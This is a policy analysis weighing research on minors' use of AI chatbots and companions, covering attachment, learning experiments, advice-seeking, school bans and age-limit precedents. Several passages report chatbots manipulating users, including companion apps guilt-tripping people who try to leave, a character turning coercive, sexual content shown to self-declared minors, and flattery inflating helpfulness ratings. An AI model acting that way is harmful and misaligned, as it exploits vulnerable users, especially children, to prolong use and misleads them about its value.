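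The results may not hold for minors either. Adults already have friendships and social habits, which a 13-year-old is still forming, and they are better at controlling impulses, which suggests the trials understate the risk to teenagers. But school puts teenagers among other people for most of the week, which could leave them better protected than a lonely adult living alone. Trials on adults can't settle whether the risk to teenagers is higher or lower.

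### Attachment

The best experiment with young people compared two ways a chatbot might talk. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American parents and their children, aged 11 to 15, two conversations in which a chatbot helped a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. Both conversations were about the same length and gave about the same advice. In one, the chatbot used warm, personal language and promised to always be there. In the other, it was kind but plain, and it pointed out that AI has no feelings.

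Of the young people who expressed a preference, 67% chose the warm chatbot, 14% chose the plain one, and the rest liked both equally. Among parents, 53% chose the warm one. On a five-point scale, the young people rated their emotional closeness to the warm chatbot at 3.6 and to the plain one at 2.8. They found the warm one more human and more trustworthy, but not significantly more helpful. A company could therefore make a chatbot less likely to encourage attachment without making it much less useful.

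Young people who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. The differences were substantial, at about 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations, but only about 35 participants preferred the plain version. The chatbot didn't cause these differences, because participants had only read two short transcripts. This is also the study's main weakness, since liking a transcript is very different from depending on a chatbot after three months of conversation.

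*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics significantly increased how much people used the apps. This is strong evidence that design can prolong use, although it comes from a general sample rather than from minors.

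Teenagers' real attachment to chatbots is easiest to see in their own writing. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzes 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' relationships with companion chatbots. The posts describe comfort that is always available, but also dependence, trouble with schoolwork, and chatbots replacing friends, and some express grief. Suh and colleagues cite research in which people felt distress, rejection or loss when an established companion changed or disappeared. A law that cuts off existing users would probably cause some of this grief, as Character.AI may have done when it barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025.

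Reddit posts cannot show how common any of this is. People who have lost sleep over a chatbot are much more likely to post about it than people who tried one and got bored, and few posters prove their age.

Suh and colleagues' one-year follow-up suggests that the purpose of using a chatbot matters more than the frequency. People who had turned to AI in 2024 for company or to escape their problems reported more difficulty controlling their use in 2025. For those who had wanted company, using AI to manage feelings accounted for 77% of that association and frequency of use for 22%. But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in 2025, so some participants may already have had the problem in 2024. Serious problems were also rare, as only seven of the 114 participants scored above the midpoint of the problematic use scale.

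### Less practice with people

Teenagers learn to handle arguments, boredom and rejection by dealing with other people. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees gives them little of that practice, and hours spent with it may replace time with friends.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. We would expect this pattern if chatbots displaced time with people, but the association is weak. Chatbot involvement one standard deviation higher predicted wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower by way of less time with people.

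Zhang and colleagues also measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether chatbots had reduced it or whether people with few friends had turned to chatbots. Nearly 63% of the original participants had dropped out. The analysis corrects for some of the differences between those who stayed and those who left, but it cannot correct for unmeasured ones.

The evidence on minors comes only from surveys taken at a single point in time. Among the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey who had used AI companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with the chatbots and 6% spent less. Some used chatbots for the social practice that critics fear they will lose, and 39% said they had applied social skills from those conversations in real life, most often to start a conversation. Teenagers may be poor judges of whether a skill came from a chatbot. Still, these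 answers don't suggest that most young users are withdrawing from people, though the 6% could be seriously harmed.

### Sexual content and self-harm

In tests, companion products have produced sexual material for users who said they were minors. Surveys suggest that some children also see unsuitable content in ordinary use. Among children aged 9 to 17 who use chatbots, 17% told Common Sense Media that one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of them had told a trusted adult. The question was not specifically about sexual content, and a child's idea of what is unsuitable may differ from a regulator's.

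None of this measures how the exposure affected them. Legislators may not need such evidence here, because many countries already restrict sexual material to adults on moral grounds. The same grounds support a minimum age of 18 for sexual role-play with chatbots, whatever the minimum age for the rest of the product.

Evidence that chatbots encourage self-harm consists mainly of lawsuits and safety tests, and there is also some evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them (3%) reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These students had chosen to use the app and keep using it, the study had no comparison group, and it may have missed people the app had badly harmed. But a legislator who counts the deaths in lawsuits has to count these reports as well, since both are individual accounts that don't show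 how common such outcomes are.

### Whether loneliness comes first

Children who use AI more are lonelier. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media points out that a single survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. Older teenagers use AI more, so age could also explain part of the gap if they are lonelier.

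There is good reason to think that distress often comes before chatbot use. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had almost twice the odds of asking a chatbot for mental health advice. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse, which chatbots cannot have caused, reported stronger dependence on AI.

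In 2024, Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, aged 13 on average, twice to test whether distress or dependence on AI came first. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* adds that the link appeared mainly among those who used AI for escape or social interaction. This is among the most relevant evidence on minors, and it counts against the claim that chatbots commonly cause mental illness. However, it concerns AI in general, and products have changed a great deal since.

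Chatbots may also help and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed Chinese students three times. Those who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but also became more anxious about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. Support from real people strengthened the benefit and weakened the harm. If that holds for younger teenagers, those who most want a chatbot's company would benefit least from it.

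In RAND's survey of people aged 12 to 21, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 92% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it helpful, though RAND's researchers warn that this may partly reflect the chatbots' flattery. Experiments with adults provide better evidence of a short-term benefit. Suh and colleagues cite research in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, treats such relief as an emerging finding. It considers dependence and displacement to be documented in some groups, but finds that nobody has yet measured how much of either chatbots cause in the population.

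### Whether younger users fare worse

Younger children may be more likely to treat a chatbot as a person. Kim and colleagues cite research in which adolescents under 15 often saw chatbots as human-like, and some described them as friends. In a British survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 35% of users aged 9 to 17 said talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend.

Within the teenage years, though, the measured differences between ages are small. Robb and Mann found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted AI companions' advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, trust in the warm chatbot fell by roughly half a point on a five-point scale between ages 11 and 15. Age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust and had no clear effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Family relationships and anxiety predicted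 which children would prefer the warm chatbot better than age did.

People who trust a chatbot more do not necessarily come to more harm from it, and the studies that measure harm provide little evidence about age. Suh and colleagues found more problematic use among older participants, but only three people in their sample were under 26. Zhang and colleagues studied only adults. The claim that companion use is worse for younger teenagers therefore rests mainly on developmental research, which makes the claim plausible but does not show how much worse companion use is for them or at what age the risk falls.

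Companion use becomes more common with age. Among AI users, 29% of 9- to 12-year-olds have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 39% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 48% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Companion use remains common among young adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that a fifth of adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots.

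About 23% of all children aged 9 to 12 have used AI for companionship, compared with 44% of those aged 16 and 17, which affects where a minimum age would do most good. For the two groups to suffer equal harm per child, each younger user would have to face almost twice the risk of an older one. A minimum age of 13 would protect the children who probably understand chatbots least, but it would leave most companion use by minors unchanged. A minimum age of 18 would cover all of it, but would also take away whatever comfort older teenagers get.

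## Assessing what minors gain and lose from chatbots in schoolwork and advice

A minimum age that covered general-purpose chatbots would also stop minors from using them for schoolwork and advice. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* reports that 54% of American middle and high school students in a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND said they used AI for school. To judge whether an age limit would do more good than harm, legislators need to know whether these students learn from chatbots and whether the advice they get is good.

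### One model with two sets of instructions

The most informative school experiment is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They ran four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, roughly ages 14 to 17, at a Turkish high school. In each session a teacher went over a topic, then the students practised on set problems and sat a closed-book exam with very similar questions.

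The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to three groups that differed only in how they practised. One group used books and notes, one used a chatbot called GPT Base and one used a chatbot called GPT Tutor. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The table gives average scores out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
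| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same as with a textbook. The margin of error for the 17% drop runs from about 3% to 30%. In a simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance, the drop was 3.5 points, or about 11%.

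The two chatbots differed only in their instructions, which the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reproduces. GPT Base had to help with the problem and follow the student's requests carefully. GPT Tutor had to ask for the student's own work first, offer small hints and never provide the full solution. Its instructions also included, for each problem, the correct answer written by teachers and a list of common mistakes. A student who typed "what is the answer?" therefore got a worked solution from GPT Base and a question from GPT Tutor.

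That was the most common opening message to GPT Base, at 31% of the total, and many other students just pasted in the problem. By the fourth session, the most common opening message to GPT Tutor was the student's own attempt at an answer.

GPT-4 solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, so its wrong answers could have misled students, but Bastani and colleagues think copying did more of the harm. The chatbot's errors in method lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, even though a teenager reading the solution might have caught them.

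Today's models rarely get school maths wrong, so it matters whether an accurate chatbot would do the same harm. On problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, students who had used GPT Base still scored an estimated 3.5 points lower on the exam, but the standard error is 2.7, so the difference could be chance. Copying a correct solution probably teaches little, but this experiment can't show that. GPT Tutor both withheld answers and used the teachers' notes, so the experiment also can't show which of these prevented the harm.

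Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. A teenager's opinion that a chatbot helps with maths is therefore weak evidence that it does. The experiment covered one school, one subject and one term, when chatbots were new. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that the tutor used "fairly simple prompt engineering", so a better one might produce gains.

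### What later trials found

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of research on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect, and 42 of those concern tools that students use. Most of the other papers were not designed to test cause and effect. In the latest round, 201 of 868 new papers were experiments or close substitutes, and 32 met the standard. A language model did the first screening, so the reviewers may have missed a few qualifying papers.

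The review concludes that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand material than when they use it to produce work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. The table, which leaves out the Turkish experiment, shows how much results differ among school-age students.

| Students | AI tool | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 (1,423) | Google's Gemini in half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Usual lessons | Scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
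| US, grades 6–8 (6,997) | Tutor giving hints on a maths platform | Same platform without the tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
| US, grade 6 (2,045 and 2,771, in two studies) | Reading and writing tool with feedback | Usual English lessons | Higher state test scores, but no random assignment |
| England, ages 14–15 (344) | Chatbot for studying two texts | Taking notes | Worse comprehension and retention |
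| US, high school (58) | Interactive textbook | Static digital textbook | Higher scores, including 3 to 7 days later |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, which is a large effect for eight weeks. But American students of about the same age gained nothing overall from a different tool, so age is unlikely to explain the difference.

How teachers and platforms used the tools probably explains more of the difference in results. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the objectives, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results. In the American trial, the tutor slowed students down, and they finished fewer questions. The tutor helped only when the platform also required three correct answers in a row before students could move on, and then on just one of the practised items.

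Later experiments do not support the simple rule that the Turkish result might suggest, that a chatbot should never give students the answer. American college students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints. Among 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, adding study prompts to a chatbot made no difference to what they learned. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may matter more than whether a company sells the product as a tutor.

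In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some of 211 American undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those with access scored higher on tests taken without AI, both immediately and a week later. The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn, which could explain some of the difference.

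Companies made or paid for some of the tools that did well. Google took part in the Sierra Leone trial and in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), in which 165 British students aged 13 to 15 did at least as well with an AI tutor as with a human one. A human tutor checked every message before the student saw it, a safeguard that teenagers using a chatbot alone don't have. The tutoring company Medly commissioned the evaluation in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which found that students gave better written answers in science after AI tutoring than after ordinary revision. Some students dropped out, and the follow-up was short.

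No study has yet shown whether gains from AI last for months or years. In one of the longest follow-ups in the review, Brazilian undergraduates who had used ChatGPT to prepare a presentation did worse on a surprise test after 45 days than those who had used ordinary sources. So if students were barred from chatbots, the average student would lose little learning that researchers can demonstrate so far, although students with a good tool and an attentive teacher could lose a great deal more.

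### Whether age changes the effect

A minimum age needs evidence that the same chatbot does more harm to a 13-year-old than to a 16-year-old. Walker and colleagues' summaries of the 42 student studies include only one comparison of age groups, which is of study time. Several other studies compare stronger and weaker students, with mixed results. The gains in Sierra Leone were larger for students who were already good at maths, while adjusting the order of practice problems in a Taiwanese trial helped beginners most.

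Bastani and colleagues studied students in three grade levels, but their analysis assumes that the chatbots had the same effect in each. They tested whether the effects differed by students' earlier marks, private tutoring and hours of study, and found little difference. Splitting the results by grade level would leave only five or six classes in each group, probably too few to detect a difference unless it was very large.

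*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) is the study that does compare ages. It uses 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an American maths platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving things on the screen. This is a difference-in-differences design that compares types of problem instead of states. If students were using chatbots to finish their work, time spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

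The model assumes that the gap widens at a steady rate β each quarter, so the total change after eleven quarters is:

e^(11β) − 1

For high school courses, β is −0.0341, which gives a fall of 31%.

| Course level | Change in time on word problems | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

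Spending less time on a problem is not necessarily harmful, since a good explanation also saves time. The stronger evidence comes from college placement tests. After ChatGPT appeared, students got through word problems faster on unsupervised tests but not on supervised ones. On supervised questions about material they should have remembered, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would have been right 60% of the time would instead be right about 53% of the time. The margin of error is wide, with the drop in odds ranging from 2% to 44%, and the people taking these tests were not those whose study time the researchers had measured. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

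The change is largest in high school and college and undetectable at age 10 or 11, which is the opposite of the pattern that would support a minimum age. Rismanchian and colleagues attribute this to older students doing more work alone, on their own devices. Their figures therefore mostly reflect how many students use chatbots and cannot show how much each user is harmed. A 12-year-old who pastes in every problem may lose more than a 17-year-old who does the same, but the placement tests that measured knowledge covered only students entering college. Younger children's study time may also fall if they get more freedom online.

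Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* quotes Chris Agnew, one of the Stanford reviewers, as saying that there is very little research on AI in early childhood and a lot in higher education. The best evidence is therefore about people too old to be affected by any proposed minimum age.

### Who asks for advice, and who else they have

Two national surveys asked Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had turned to a chatbot for advice when feeling low or stressed. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reported that 13.1% of 1,058 respondents had done so by early 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reported that 19.2% of 1,009 respondents had by that November.

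Regular use does not seem to have grown. In the first survey, 65.5% of those who had asked for advice did so at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the second. These regular users made up 8.6% of all young people in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. The comparison is rough because the surveys had slightly different questions and drew on different panels, but it suggests that most of the new users had asked for advice only once or a few times.

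Older respondents were more likely to have asked a chatbot for advice. In the second survey, 10% of those aged 12 to 14 had done so, compared with 19% at 15 to 17 and 25% at 18 to 21, before adjusting the sample to match the population. A minimum age of 15 would therefore affect fairly few of the young people who ask.

What they would lose depends partly on whether they have anyone else to ask. Among Americans aged 12 to 17, 18% had a major depressive episode in the past year, and 40% of those received no mental health care. This untreated group is about 7% of the age group, or roughly 1.8 million people. The later survey also implies that about seven in ten of those who had asked a chatbot had not discussed their mental health with a doctor in the past six months. Many of them probably did not need a doctor, and some probably talked to a parent or school counsellor, so neither figure measures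 how many young people have only a chatbot to ask.

Secrecy may be part of the appeal. About 63% of those who asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult. Requiring a parent's consent could therefore deter some of them, even if most parents would agree. Secrecy also leaves no adult able to notice bad advice.

Neither survey examined the chatbots' answers. Most users called the advice helpful, but the Turkish students' misjudgements are a good reason to be careful with such ratings. Safety tests don't measure the typical answer either. The closest thing to a trial of benefit is a six-week study of 486 American undergraduates, who either used a wellbeing app or went without it. The app increased resilience and reduced loneliness but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. This is modest evidence that a purpose-built product helps adults,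 and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT helps 14-year-olds.

The surveys also covered only emotional distress, not birth control or abusive homes. Civil liberties groups raised those two subjects in the COPPA debate, and a private source of advice may matter most there.

### New York stops at grade 8, Los Angeles at none

School districts have started setting limits without waiting for better evidence. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year ban on student use of generative AI through grade 8, which most students finish at 13 or 14. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's public school students. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that high school students may make limited use of AI for subjects such as "AI literacy" and career preparation. Students with disabilities and those learning English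 can still use assistive technology.

The Los Angeles school district went further, blocking generative AI on every student laptop and tablet, whatever the student's age, which surprised parents and the school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The restriction applies for the 2026–27 school year while the district writes new guidelines (Sunil, 2026, *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*).

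Both districts had restricted a chatbot before. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, recounts that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it on school devices and networks a month later. By May 2023, New York's chancellor wanted to "embrace" it, and that August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy. Neither district had trial results from its own schools to justify the ban or the reversal.

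Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that supporters of New York's ban argue that many AI programs have doubtful academic value and encourage students to rely on them instead of thinking. Parents had pressed for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council had signed a letter asking for a halt. The head of the teachers' union said that schools should not use new products until somebody has vetted them. The Turkish experiment gives good support to the worry about reliance, and vetting products first is a reasonable precaution. Neither argument is a reason to draw the line between grades 8 and 9 in particular.

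The research fits New York's cutoff poorly. An ordinary chatbot harmed Turkish students in grades 9 to 11, just above the cutoff, and the large fall in study time was among high school and college students. The ban also covers AI tutors, including in the middle school grades where tools with close teacher involvement produced some of the better results. New York's narrow rules for high schools may limit the mismatch, since they do not seem to allow a chatbot for ordinary maths practice either.

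Banning chatbots on school devices also misses much of the use that seems to do harm. The ALEKS data suggest that students mostly use chatbots to get through work when nobody is watching, and a student blocked on a school laptop can use a phone at home. A student who has only the school laptop loses access altogether. Rismanchian and colleagues recommend more work in formats chatbots can't complete, but accept that newer models will keep reducing the number of such formats.

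For learning, the evidence supports regulating chatbots' design more than users' age. The Turkish experiment randomly assigned students of the same ages to the same model with different instructions, and the harm appeared with only one set of instructions. This evidence is much stronger than any on age, but it comes from one school and a 2023 model, and later trials had conflicting results on which safeguards work. Legislators could reasonably require companies to test tutoring products with students before selling them to schools, but would have less basis for mandating a particular safeguard, such as withholding answers. The advice surveys support neither an age limit nor a design rule, because they did not measure whether the advice helped.

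## Judging which precedents apply to chatbots

Nobody has yet measured the effects of a minimum age for chatbots, so legislators argue from existing age limits. Whether a drinking or driving age supports a minimum age for chatbots depends on what made the older limit work. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie proposed a way to check this in their 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy*.

### What has to carry over

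Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, describe how Tennessee cut class sizes and reading scores rose. California then did the same quickly and on a large scale, but the policy failed. The state had to hire many less experienced teachers and take space from other activities that helped pupils learn.

A nutrition programme failed to transfer for a different reason. In Tamil Nadu, India, it gave poor mothers food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it. Their children became better nourished. The same programme had no effect in Bangladesh, because mothers-in-law controlled the family's food there.

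Weinberger (2014), in *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of the book, sets out the reasoning as three premises:

1. The policy had a good effect somewhere.
2. It can work by the same mechanism in the new place.
3. The conditions it needs, which Cartwright and Hardie call support factors, are present there.

Even when all three hold, they show only that the policy will help some people in the new place. It could still do more harm than good overall. Weinberger writes the nutrition case as an equation:

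I = a₁ + a₂I₀ + a₃BE + a₄Z

Here I is an infant's health, I₀ is its earlier health, E is the education of the person who controls the food, B is the support factors (such as having enough food in the house), Z is everything else, and the a's are constants. Because B multiplies E, education has no effect where B is zero. In Bangladesh, the programme educated someone who did not control the food, so E did not include that person's education.

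Whether a precedent applies depends on how you describe the policy. Described as "educate mothers", the policy does not transfer to Bangladesh, but described as "educate whoever controls the food", it does. Weinberger objects that the book gives little guidance on choosing a description. "Educate whoever looks after the child" is just as general and might point to a different person.

Whether an age limit is a precedent for chatbots depends on how it works. If the drinking age works by keeping young people from a dangerous product, it is a precedent for limiting almost anything, but if it works by keeping drunk teenagers from driving, it has little to do with chatbots. The driving explanation fits the data better, since crashes made up about three-fifths of the jump in deaths at 21.

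Weinberger adds that you cannot infer how much weaker the effect will be from knowing that a condition is partly present. The method is therefore better for ruling out a precedent than for showing that it applies.

### Drinking

The drinking age has the best evidence of any precedent, but that evidence depends on several facts about alcohol. One is that harm rises with the number of drinks. Hours spent with a chatbot don't predict harm in the same way, because an hour of algebra has little in common with an hour of romantic role-play.

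Ambrose similarly objects that alcohol and tobacco harm children whatever the brand, because every brand contains the same dangerous compounds, while chatbots differ from one another. This is a good argument against a limit on all chatbots, but a much weaker one against a limit on one defined use, such as sexual role-play. Ambrose also writes that research does not show chatbots causing harm on the scale of alcohol. That is true, but the trials so far lasted weeks and enrolled adults, so they could not have shown such harm.

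Alcohol can injure people within hours, so even a modest cut in drinking saved lives. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is suicide, and the evidence linking the two consists of individual cases. If the main harm from chatbots is slow, such as dependence or having fewer friends, the value of a partial limit depends on whether it reduces use among the heaviest users.

Beer stays the same from year to year, which helped researchers and also matters for policy. Brewers can't make a beer that gets adults drunk but not 16-year-olds, so the law has to keep 16-year-olds away from beer, whereas a chatbot company can give them a different chatbot.

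Finally, a shop assistant can look at a customer, ask for identification only if the customer seems young, and keep no copy. A chatbot company has no check that intrudes so little. But one part of alcohol enforcement transfers well. Police can send young people into shops to try to buy beer, and a regulator can just as easily open chatbot accounts that look like a 14-year-old's.

### Driving

Graduated licensing relies on beginners getting safer with practice, and crash records show that they do. Staged access to chatbots would need users to get safer with practice too, but nobody has tested this by following new users from their first conversation.

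The little evidence available is discouraging. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, though they may have differed from other users from the start. In the Turkish maths experiment, many students with the ordinary chatbot copied its answers instead of practising maths.

McLean, in *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We’re Giving It Our Hearts*, tried Character.AI with one account registered to an 18-year-old and another to a 13-year-old. On both, she could talk to a character that had turned coercive when she tried to leave. She asks of teenagers learning about relationships, "What kind of practice is this?" This is one person's test, and it came before the company closed open-ended chat to minors. But her question points to a gap in the analogy with learner driving, because a learner driver practises the skill that the full licence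 requires, while a teenager talking to a companion that never gets bored may be practising something else.

A learner driver also has an adult in the next seat who can see the road. Parents are poorly placed to supervise chatbot use in the same way. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told a Senate hearing that about seven in ten teenagers use AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents know it (Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*). Parents could read the conversations, but then teenagers could no longer ask questions in private. Ambrose warns that losing this privacy would be most dangerous for children whose parents do not have their interests at heart.

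Teachers are better placed to supervise chatbot use. The gains in Sierra Leone came in teacher-led lessons, so the supervised stage of graduated licensing has a workable equivalent in classrooms. It has no equivalent when a child uses a chatbot alone at home at midnight.

The other half of graduated licensing, which keeps beginners out of the most dangerous conditions, may apply better to chatbots because it doesn't depend on practice. It does require evidence about which conditions are most dangerous. Researchers had that evidence for night driving and teenage passengers, but legislators have mostly plausible guesses about chatbots.

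### The consent age of 13

COPPA provides no evidence for a chatbot age limit, because nobody has shown that 13 works as a safety limit. The only advantage of copying that number into a chatbot law is that parents and companies already know what to do with it.

COPPA is more useful for what Hardie and Cartwright call a premortem, in which planners imagine that a policy has failed and ask why. The obvious candidate is false birth dates, which undermined COPPA's age limit and could do the same to any rule that let chatbot companies rely on a typed birth date.

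### Social media

Social media is the precedent that people cite most for chatbots. Companies profit when people keep using either product, and some put companion chatbots inside their social media apps. But the argument for a social media age limit relies heavily on peer networks. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch argue in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026) that if every student in a school district quit, they would have more time for each other, and no child would be left out for being offline. A companion chatbot has no such network, so a 14-year-old who gives one up loses no contact with classmates.

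An age limit is easier to maintain for chatbots in one way, because children have less reason to go back to be with friends, as one Australian 14-year-old did with Snapchat. But a child also loses almost nothing by switching to another chatbot, whereas leaving Snapchat for an obscure app means losing touch with friends. Displacement to other services is therefore likely to be worse with chatbots, especially if the law covers only some chatbots.

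Researchers disagree about the evidence that social media causes harm. Haidt and Rausch cite a review of 32 experiments in which people who cut their use became less depressed and anxious, though most of the experiments lasted a week or two. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, describe the causal research as inconclusive, with randomised trials tending to find small, conflicting or no effects. Even conclusive evidence about social media would not settle whether chatbots cause harm, because they are a different product.

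Evidence about the companies applies better to chatbots. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young user, and Haidt and Rausch quote internal documents in which Meta's researchers worried that its products were addictive. Both companies also make chatbots. This record is a good reason to distrust their assurances and demand their data, but a weaker reason to set the minimum age at 16 rather than 14. It is also weaker evidence about OpenAI and Character.AI, which did not build the social media platforms.

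Hardie and Cartwright's example of cameras in car parks is useful for thinking about evasion. Police should make the cameras visible if they work by deterring thieves, but hide them and stay close by if they work by catching thieves. An age limit can likewise work by changing what families think is normal or by blocking accounts. In Australia, ideas of what was normal changed more than use did. Changing norms may work less well for companion chatbots, because so many young people who confide in a chatbot tell nobody, and parents can't refuse use they don't know about.

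| Precedent | Evidence that the limit works | Same mechanism for chatbots? | Conditions it needs | Present for chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking, 21 | Strong, for crashes | Mostly not | In-person sale, stable product | No |
| Driving, in stages | Good, for the youngest drivers | Unknown whether practice helps | Licence, supervising adult | Mainly in classrooms |
| COPPA, 13 | None as a safety limit | Nothing to compare | Companies that know users' ages | Not reliably |
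| Social media, 16 | Small early effect on use, none shown on harm | Partly, through design that prolongs use | Age checks that companies apply, few substitutes | Checks possible, many substitutes |

### Three positions on the analogy

The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots. One of its sponsors, Mark Warner, said that Congress and the industry "can't afford to wait until more kids are hurt" (Senator Warner's office, *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). According to the bill's findings, companion chatbots expose children to grooming, addiction and self-harm, and "exploit the developmental vulnerabilities of minors" (U.S. Senate, *GUARD Act*, 2026). The findings don't mention any other age limit.

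The Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously in April, as parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Its backers include groups that rarely agree, such as the National Parents Union and the socially conservative Family Research Council. The child-safety group Fairplay welcomed the bill's introduction.

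The sponsors' allies argue from precedent more than the sponsors do. After Babel's *Don’t Give Your Child Any AI Companions* argues that parents and governments waited for proof about social media until it was too entrenched to remove, and that we should avoid repeating that mistake. It also asks whether we would send children to play with friendly aliens before we knew they were safe. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* also argues from past neglect, contrasting the strict rules for medical technology with a decade of inattention to screens. Both arguments are about when to act, and neither depends on a drinking age or a licensing age having worked.

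The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank where Ambrose works, replies that legislators are "recycling this playbook" from social media, where it did not work. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill would treat a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike, give parents no say, and make adults prove their age to access lawful speech. Techdirt's *Free Speech Experts* quotes two scholars who share the last concern and fear that age rules will leave behind "an infrastructure of surveillance and censorship".

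ITIF also objects that children will get round a ban and that a ban will cut them off from useful support. These objections are in tension, but they can both be true if cautious children obey and reckless ones don't, which would be the worst outcome. ITIF would need evidence about who obeys, and the Australian surveys do not yet provide it.

A third group would restrict what chatbots do instead of who may use them. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* listed more than 80 state bills in May 2026 and described only one, in Minnesota, as keeping minors off chatbots. Most of the others targeted manipulative features or extreme harms such as encouragement of suicide. In Congress, a bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic conversations with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill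 to regulate AI companion chatbots for* (2026)).

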